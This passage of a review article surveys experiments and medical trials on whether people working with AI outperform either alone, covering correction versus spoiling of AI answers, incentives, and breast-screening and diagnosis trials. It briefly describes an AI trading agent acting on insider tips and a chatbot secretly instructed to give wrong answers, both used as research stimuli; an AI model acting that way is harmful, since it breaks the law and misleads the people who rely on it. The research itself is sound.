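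In 25 of the 39 studies, researchers added to the problem by scoring participants' answers under a different rule from the one that determined their pay. In 14 studies, they paid all participants the same amount.

This objection weakens explanations of why people did badly, such as automation bias, more than it weakens the averages in the meta-analyses. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed randomised experiment can show whether AI raised or lowered accuracy, even if participants could not have worked out the best answer. But low synergy in such an experiment may reflect poor instructions, and people who know their own job might do better.

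### Conversation instead of one-way advice

Most of the older experiments showed participants an AI's answer and asked for a final decision, whereas people can question a chatbot, ask it to explain a step or point out a mistake. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5% right, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, got 71%. People working with GPT-4o gained about 24 percentage points and did better than the model alone.

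Participants also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice they could not discuss. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Conversation may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

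AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak participants by about 59%, which fits Agrawal and colleagues' prediction that tools narrow differences in skill. But the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that working well with AI is partly a separate ability.

### A simulated day at the office

The human part of CoworkerBench comes closer to ordinary work. Each participant took over a job at a fictional company for a day, with email, chat, a calendar and files. Language models played the colleagues, and another model graded the day against a list of checks, each describing one thing the employee had to do or avoid. In one benchmark task, for example, a television programming director must deal with a displaced show but must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees.

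In the main study, 21 professionals from business and finance did the same eight workdays, about half of them with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Astra 6 model. Another 33 people did a selection of 28 other workdays, always with the assistant. Barres and colleagues also ran the models alone on the same tasks. A day counted as perfect if it met every check.

| | Checks met, 8 tasks | Perfect days, 8 tasks | Checks met, 28 tasks | Perfect days, 28 tasks |
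|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% | not tested | not tested |
| People with the assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% | 58.7% | 19.8% |
| Astra 6 alone | 70.0% | 8.6% | 85.0% | 46.5% |
| Astra 6.2 alone | 79.1% | 54.0% | 93.7% | 76.9% |

The assistant raised the share of checks that participants met by 20.2 percentage points on average (interval 13.9 to 26.5), and 19 of the 21 participants improved. This is strong evidence of augmentation, but people with the assistant still met fewer checks than Astra 6 did alone.

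Perfect days give a different result on the eight main tasks. People with the assistant had almost three times as many as Astra 6 alone and four times as many as people alone, which looks like synergy. A perfect day may matter more to someone who answers for the work, because one broken promise to a customer can outweigh a dozen correct emails. However, Barres and colleagues chose these eight tasks partly because models tended to fail them. On the other 28 tasks, which ranged from hard to easy, Astra 6 alone had more than twice as many perfect days as people with the assistant.

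The comparison also put the participants at a disadvantage. They knew nothing about the company, and its clock ran eight times faster than normal, so a working day lasted at most an hour. Many of the 28 tasks relied on spreadsheets or documents, which the assistant could not open. The 39.6% figure is therefore a minimum for what such professionals can do, and the gap between them and the models would probably be smaller in a familiar job.

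People came closest to the average model on discretion, such as keeping a confidence or treating a colleague fairly. Participants, some of whom used the assistant, met 56% of these checks, compared with 57% for the average model and 80% for the best model. On technical checks, the average model met 95% and participants met 69%.

Participants also overestimated their own scores by 27 points on average, and their estimates bore no relation to their actual scores. People who cannot tell how well they have done are poorly placed to vouch for the work, with or without AI.

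### Ordering stock with a language model

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did find synergy. In its experiment, 69 classroom volunteers played a game based on sales data from the clothing company H&M. In each round, players decided how much of a product to order without knowing how much customers would buy. Their score was their profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

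Players who saw the advice of a standard ordering formula scored 0.466. A language model that used the same formula scored 0.482 on its own. Players who saw the formula's advice, the model's advice and its written reasoning scored 0.534, about 10% more than the model alone. The experiment did not test unaided people, because even the players without the language model had the formula's advice.

A team average can beat both alternatives even if nobody benefits from the teamwork. Weak players might copy the AI while strong players ignore it, so that each does only as well as the better of the two would have done alone. Baek and colleagues therefore calculated the minimum share of players who must have gained. Suppose 70% of people would score at most 0.5 whether they relied on themselves or the AI, but only 30% of those who combine the two score that low. Then at least 40% must have done better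 by combining them. The minimums for the three versions of the game were 60%, 30% and 36%.

Players improved on the model's advice by reacting to sudden changes in demand, allowing for the seasons and noticing missing orders. They also saw the results of their decisions after every round, the kind of feedback Berger and colleagues recommend.

The benefit depended on who made the decisions. In another version, the language model placed the orders and the player could give it general guidance every four rounds. This scored 0.464, slightly below the model alone. These players mostly watched a machine and had few chances to step in, a problem Bainbridge would probably have recognised. The experiment used fast, inexpensive models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and people might add less to a stronger model.

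### Decisions without liability

A short experiment can show whether a tool improves people's scores on a particular task. It can also test the AI alone, which is difficult in settings where the law requires a person to decide. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the person improved the AI's answer or merely passed it on. Where a person has to decide anyway, Vaccaro and colleagues consider it suitable to measure augmentation, which is whether people do better with the AI than without it. On that measure, the experiments mostly favour the view that AI tools amplify human judgement.

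Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most to the person who answers for them. Suppose an AI alone makes 10 errors in 100 cases, 3 of them dangerous, while a doctor using it makes 12 errors, 1 of them dangerous. The doctor is less accurate than the AI alone, but if a dangerous error does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the doctor has cut total harm by more than half.

An experiment without liability cannot show how people behave when they could lose their licence over a mistake. CoworkerBench paid participants $100 a day and up to $50 more for meeting the checks, which gave them a reason to try hard but put nobody's career at risk. Hullman and colleagues point out that people do not bring their real-world goals into an experiment. A lawyer who might face a lawsuit could read an AI's draft more carefully than a volunteer would. But the lawyer could also face Woods's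 double bind and reject sound advice or follow bad advice. The laboratory averages could therefore be too low or too high for professionals.

These experiments also provide little evidence about who does the extra work, because participants usually hand in an answer and leave, and no supervisor has to check it. A session of 30 cases is too short for people to lose skills or grow careless, as they might after months of seeing the tool answer correctly. Trials with practising doctors come closer to real decisions, though many also use written cases instead of patients.

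## Laboratory experiments: whether people catch the AI's errors

When a person who makes the final decision disagrees with an AI, they can correct its mistake or replace its right answer with a wrong one. Average scores combine these two outcomes. Experiments that count them separately show that some people give up right answers when they see the AI's answer, while others keep wrong ones.

### The correction condition

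If a person accepted every answer from an AI, the final decisions would be exactly as accurate as the AI. Each correction adds a right answer and each spoiled answer removes one, so

accuracy of final decisions − accuracy of the AI = share of cases corrected − share of cases spoiled.

The person therefore improves on the AI only if they fix more of its answers than they make wrong. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the AI read 90 correctly. The doctor corrected 4 of its errors but changed 8 of its right answers to wrong ones, which left 86 correct.

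*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) applies this accounting to decisions in which a person gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns.

| First answer | AI | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Compared with the AI alone |
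|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | Same |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | Corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | Spoiled |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | Same |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | Same |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | Corrected |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | Spoiled |
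| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | Same |

Detrimental over-reliance is the pattern closest to automation bias, because the person had the right answer and gave it up.

Most people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Campagner and colleagues prove that, if people always do this, synergy requires them to be right more often than wrong both when they overrule the AI and when they switch to its answer. The first condition makes the final decisions better than the AI's, and the second makes them better than people's own first answers. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first condition matters, because final decisions that are better than the AI's are also better than the person's first answers.

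Researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept right advice more often than they reject it and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. This doesn't guarantee synergy, because someone can meet both standards and still do worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right in most disagreements, wrongly overruling it even a small share of the time can outweigh many good corrections.

### Seven sets of medical decisions

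Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to data from seven earlier studies. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final one. In five of the studies, the researchers simulated the AI's answers.

In the table below, a "possible correction" is a case where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. A "case at risk" is one where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

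| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decisions | Possible corrections kept | Cases at risk spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
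| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

The final decisions were better than the clinicians' first diagnoses in all seven studies, but better than the AI in only the last three. In those three, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that a human and an AI together are more likely to outperform either one alone when the human is the better of the two.

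Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures fell short of the AI because they rejected its advice in most of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. On the knee scans, they stuck to a wrong diagnosis in 238 of 284 such cases. The researchers themselves blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But clinicians in the four failures corrected the AI in 85% to 91% of the cases where they could have, a higher share than in two of the three successes.

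The AI's lead also meant that clinicians had more chances to spoil its correct answers than to correct its errors. On the heart traces, the AI was 11 points more accurate than the clinicians, which left 173 cases at risk and only 83 possible corrections. The clinicians kept 71 of the corrections but spoiled 102 of the cases at risk. To do better than the AI, they would have had to spoil fewer than 71 of the 173, or about 41%.

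The clinicians may also have stuck to their diagnoses because they had committed to them before they saw the AI's answer, and people may be reluctant to admit a mistake. In many workplaces the AI's draft comes first, so the reviewer never forms an independent view to defend.

### How much there is to correct

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on how often people could correct an AI. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online workers on 3,957 items. Each item asked whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should obey an order, or whether statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

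The humans scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 65.3%. They often got different items wrong. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Nobody has that knowledge, so the gain depends on how well a decision-maker handles disagreements. If a person keeps a share k of the possible corrections and spoils a share s of the cases at risk, the gain over Sonnet in percentage points is

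12.7k − 15.5s.

A person who keeps 40% of the possible corrections and spoils 30% of the cases at risk gains 5.08 − 4.65, or about 0.4 points, for a final score of 65.7%. If the same person spoils a third of the cases at risk, the gain disappears. Tossing a coin in every disagreement would lose 1.4 points.

Two features of the experiment probably made corrections easier to find than in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI still made many mistakes and excluded several on which it was almost always right. They also combined three people's answers, whereas the person responsible for a decision often works alone. On the questions about culture, individual workers were right 60% of the time and groups of three were right 71% of the time.

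Human answers were nonetheless more useful than a second AI's for catching Sonnet's errors. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, was slightly more accurate overall than the human groups, but the groups corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes on seven of the eight sets of tasks because Gemini and Sonnet tended to fail on the same items. This supports Catalini and colleagues' assumption that an AI checker shares many of another AI's blind spots.

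Shi and colleagues tried to exploit these differences with software. In 260 set-ups, a program chose between the human and the AI answer, usually by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each set-up, chosen after the results were known, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points worse than those from the better of the two sources.

### People with help corrected less

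In another part of the experiment, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, before giving their own. Shi and colleagues shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in them, so that people would not simply pick the one with the highest confidence.

The overall score barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. People with help agreed with Sonnet more often, whether it was right or wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. On items that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. As a share of all items, people with help were right where Sonnet was wrong on 7.1% and wrong where Sonnet was right on 10.7%, compared with 12.7% and 15.5% for people without help.

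Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was on the list, people seldom picked the right one. In the deception task, only 11% of the responses that chose a listed answer chose the right one.

One item concerned an AI trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three people who answered without help agreed. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, but they were less confident than the first group, so they apparently had doubts and followed the AI anyway.

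A second form of help divided each item into smaller questions, and Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about. With this help, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong, a drop similar to Sonnet's, but rose by 11.5 points on items it got right. Their overall score was 64.5%, compared with about 63.4% for Gemini alone. They corrected about 8.0% of all items and spoiled 6.9%, so they narrowly met the condition for synergy with Gemini even though they made fewer corrections than people working alone.

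That small gain might not satisfy someone who answers for accidents. On detailed plans that were unsafe for the robot to carry out, people gave the right answer 89.7% of the time without help, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's list and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. If the help caused these differences, it made people better at approving safe plans but worse at stopping dangerous ones.

Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that the help caused the drop in corrections. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so they describe the comparisons as observational, not causal. The people who received help may have differed from those who did not. The drop is large and appears with both forms of help, but a randomised experiment would be needed to establish how much of it the help caused.

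*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On 952 test items, groups of online workers scored 49.9% and the model scored 68.9%. The best rule for combining their answers scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a true gain of that size, so the observed gain could easily be noise.

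The groups were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Since the model was 19 points more accurate, it must have been right and the groups wrong on about 28%. To match the model's accuracy, a decision-maker would therefore have to correct its errors in the first set of cases at more than three times the rate at which they rejected its right answers in the second. Someone who chose correctly in 60% of each kind of disagreement would score almost 6 points lower than the model alone.

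Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on items where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The benefit came mainly from people adopting the model's right answers, though people in this experiment did not clearly lose their ability to correct it.

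Both experiments used members of the public, who had no professional knowledge to draw on. Specialists might correct more of the AI's errors, as the clinicians in the endoscopy studies did, although those clinicians also gave their own diagnosis first.

### Following a chatbot that is often wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used random assignment to test how people respond to bad advice. They gave participants seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind and a right one that takes some thought. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

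In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people without the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

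Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out one's own. The 79.8% figure overstates the problem because the wrong advice was the mistake that many people make anyway, so some who followed it would have been wrong without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes people who never opened the chatbot.

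Participants may have had good reason to follow the chatbot. They did not know it would be wrong so often, and most people's experience of chatbots would suggest trusting one on a short puzzle. Hullman and colleagues' objection to experiments that leave out such information applies here. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is the better judge. Access to this unreliable chatbot raised the average score slightly, to about 51%.

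A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer replaced it with the right one 19.7% of the time. Under time pressure, they did so only 6.2% of the time. A reviewer with a long queue of AI drafts may face similar pressure.

### Pay and feedback

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which came at a random point.

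| | Without pay and feedback | With pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when it was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice, without making them reject right advice more often. Participants still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Pay and feedback raised scores even more on the one puzzle that participants had to solve without the chatbot. Participants who received both averaged 63.3% on the puzzles where they could consult the chatbot, about the same as the 64.2% on the puzzle where they could not. The experiment cannot show whether pay or feedback had the larger effect, because everyone in the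 group received both.

Higher financial stakes had a similar but incomplete effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Participants asked for AI advice less often and gave more right answers when advice was available, but they still admitted that they did not know an answer far less often than people without AI. A professional who recognises that the evidence is too thin can order another test or consult a colleague, so losing the habit of admitting ignorance could do harm even if average accuracy improves.

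Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), like Huang and colleagues, argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* that people may rationally accept advice they expect to be worse than their own judgement, because working out the answer takes effort. Higher stakes, such as a threat of blame, make this less likely, but the temptation disappears only if working out the answer takes no effort. Holstein and colleagues propose paying a bonus for solving a case independently. If a person values the effort at 1 unit of money and would be right 85% of the time, a bonus of about 1.18 units for each right answer would, on average, make up for the effort.

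One experiment compared three pay schemes among 180 people who classified distorted photographs with help from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had worked out the answer themselves instead of accepting the AI's. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for independent answers on photographs where the AI was unsure. The maximum pay was the same for everyone.

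The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the final decisions. The bonus that applied to every photograph paid people to work independently even when the AI was clearly better, so they pursued the extra money instead of the best answer. The targeted bonus also has a flaw, because it doesn't reward people for catching mistakes that the AI makes with confidence.

### Making errors easier to find

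Another approach is to make checking easier. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier experiments found that explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. An explanation that highlights the relevant line in a document can do that, whereas a fluent argument for the AI's answer may just make the answer more persuasive. This could be why the short reasons in Shi and colleagues' experiment did not help people find the right alternative.

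*Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews research on chatbot advice, reports that cited sources can help users reject wrong answers, while explanations can increase reliance on the chatbot. Both can also make people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Measures that force users to stop and think can reduce over-reliance, although users tend to like them less.

Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict. An AI that shows evidence without a verdict resembles the kind of program Woods wanted in 1985.

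Shi and colleagues also suggest asking for a person's own judgement before showing the AI's. The seven clinical studies did this, and the clinicians kept most of their right answers. But in four of the studies, they also kept so many wrong ones that they did worse than the AI. Answering first may help people correct the AI's errors without helping them recognise when it is right. It also saves no work, because the person does the whole task before the AI contributes anything.

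Habits of checking AI answers, or of not checking them, may also spread between colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population in which people copy what they see others do. When others could see unchecked use of AI but not checking, only 4% of the simulated users verified answers. Nearly all of them verified answers when checking became highly visible, though smaller increases in visibility had only a partial effect. Making checking easier without making it more visible did not reduce the harm from bad decisions. These results come from a computer model with strong assumptions about imitation.

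Most of these remedies take time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers should account for this time, because a gain in accuracy that requires constant monitoring or long deliberation may just shift the burden to the user. Shi and colleagues found that people who took much longer over their answers with AI help were not consistently more accurate.

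In the worked example, the human answer and Sonnet's would differ on 282 of 1,000 items. If the decision-maker spent five minutes settling each disagreement, the work would take 23.5 hours and yield about 4 more right answers than Sonnet alone, or one every five and a half hours. Compared with the human answers alone, the same work would yield about 32 more right answers, or one every 44 minutes. Neither figure includes the time people spent answering the 1,000 items.

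## Randomised trials in medical practice

The participants in randomised medical trials are licensed clinicians, and in several trials they treat real patients and remain responsible for them. The largest saving in work came from a Swedish breast-screening trial in which most scans no longer went to a second doctor. In trials that added AI advice without changing the clinician's duties, the advice sometimes improved decisions but saved little or no time.

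### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* suggests that double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But the second reading doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

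The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, two read each scan that scored 10, and all of them could see the score. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after looking at the scan without them.

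The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to work on. They alone decided whether to recall a woman for more tests, and could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

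| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main purpose was to check that fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI procedure passed the test. Because that range includes an increase, the trial did not establish that the procedure reduces interval cancers.

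Some of the extra cancers may not have been worth finding. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but the interval rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers afterwards. Many of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, some might never have caused harm, and part of the difference could be chance. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

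### Where the 44% saving came from

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Both totals follow from the published counts if each consensus meeting counts as two readings. The second readings in the AI group include those for 368 scans that the program did not score, which two radiologists read as usual.

| Readings | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 53,043 | 52,872 |
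| Second reading | 4,168 | 52,872 |
| Consensus meetings | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Calculated total | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Reported total | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Almost all of the saving therefore comes from second readings that the protocol removed. Lång and colleagues counted readings instead of minutes, so these figures don't show whether AI made radiologists faster. Looking at a scan twice, first without the marks and then with them, could take longer than looking once. But each remaining reading would have to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely because most scans had low scores and no marks.

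The same radiologists did the remaining reading, but the trial changed how they shared responsibility. For about 92% of the women in the AI group, one radiologist made a decision that two used to make, unless that radiologist called a consensus meeting. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The number of consensus meetings barely changed, so single readers did not pass many more cases to their colleagues. Staff who carried out the follow-up tests saw 83 more women, and 76 of those extra recalls correspond to extra cancers.

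AI did more than choose which readings to drop. If the 0.44 figure applies to Sweden, removing the second reader without a replacement would have led to about 23 missed cancers among the 53,043 women. Instead, the AI group detected 76 more cancers than the control group. The trial had no group with a single reader and no AI, and no group with AI alone, so it cannot show how much the risk scores, the marks and the radiologists each contributed.

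The radiologists clearly helped by keeping false alarms down. The program labelled 655 scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. Recalling all 655 would have sent about 400 more women for tests, increasing the group's recalls by more than a third. Some of these dismissals may have been mistakes, but most must have been right, since the whole AI group had only about 82 interval cancers.

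Hernström and colleagues also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They hoped readers would raise fewer false alarms on scans scored as low risk and miss fewer cancers on scans scored as high risk. This deliberately uses the same human tendency that causes automation bias, and it works only if the scores are good. In smaller experiments that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. The interval cancer results in MASAI suggest that such errors did not outweigh the benefit, at least with this program and mostly experienced radiologists.

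Gommers told reporters that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. Radiologists would then still work the same hours, and patients would benefit.

### Help during a colonoscopy

AI can also improve detection without removing a human step. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software highlights possible growths on the video, but the doctor still carries out the whole examination. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%.

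This is strong evidence of augmentation, and it fits the bicycle analogy well. The doctor can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, which is easier than reading a long argument for a diagnosis. However, the first trial's gains were in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer. Doctors may also come to depend on the highlighting. In one before-and-after study, their unaided detection rate fell after they had used AI routinely.

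### Language models for diagnosis and treatment

Two American trials gave physicians a chatbot and left the rest of their task unchanged. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

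In the second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five written cases. One question was how to follow up a spot on the lung found by chance on a scan. The right course depends partly on what the patient wants and how likely they are to come back, so this trial tested payoff judgement more directly than the first.

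| | Diagnosis trial (median) | Management trial (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Time per case without GPT-4 | 565 seconds | 690 seconds |
| Time per case with GPT-4 | 519 seconds | 802 seconds |

In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference to physicians' scores or the time they took. After adjustment, it raised the score by 2 points (interval −4 to 8) and changed the time by −82 seconds (interval −195 to 31). The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it. Physicians could have scored much higher by copying its answers, so access to the model did not give them its accuracy.

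The physicians may have trusted their own diagnosis too much, as the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' worst cases seem to have done. They may also have asked worse questions than the researchers, who developed their prompts through repeated testing and pasted in the whole case. Goh and colleagues think that training in using the chatbot might help. Physicians who already used one more than once a month gained 5 points, but the interval runs from −7 to 16, so this could easily be noise.

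In the management trial, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points after adjustment (interval 2.7 to 10.2). But physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case (interval 17 to 221 seconds), an increase of 17%. At that pace, a physician with GPT-4 would finish about 36 such cases in an eight-hour day, compared with about 42 without it.

Goh and colleagues suggest that using the chatbot made physicians pause and think about the patient's circumstances. Physicians may also have copied its points, since those with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. The scoring gave credit for correct points without deducting any for wrong ones, which favoured the long answers GPT-4 tends to write. The trial provides good evidence of augmentation on this scoring scale, but no evidence of synergy.

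Both trials used a model from 2023 and written cases in which someone had already collected and organised the relevant facts. A stronger model would probably give better advice, but physicians would still have to recognise good advice and act on it. The model's 92% also does not measure how well it would do with a patient who describes their symptoms unclearly.

Economists had seen a similar pattern with older AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and took longer when they had them. Information about the patient's history did improve their decisions. The economists concluded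 that, unless radiologists could learn to use the predictions better, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

### Trials with planted errors

Planting errors in AI output is a more direct test of whether doctors catch them than an ordinary trial, in which researchers have to wait for the AI to make a mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

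Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group's average score on those cases was about 23 points lower. That average includes physicians who never looked at the bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

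The trial shows that training did not make these physicians reliable at checking AI advice. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because it had no group working without AI. Good advice probably raised the other group's score, so the trial measures the difference between good and bad advice. It cannot show whether physicians do worse with an unreliable chatbot than with none.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to direct physicians' attention. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with three planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light rating each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three other language models. Physicians shown this information scored 7.6 points higher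 than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

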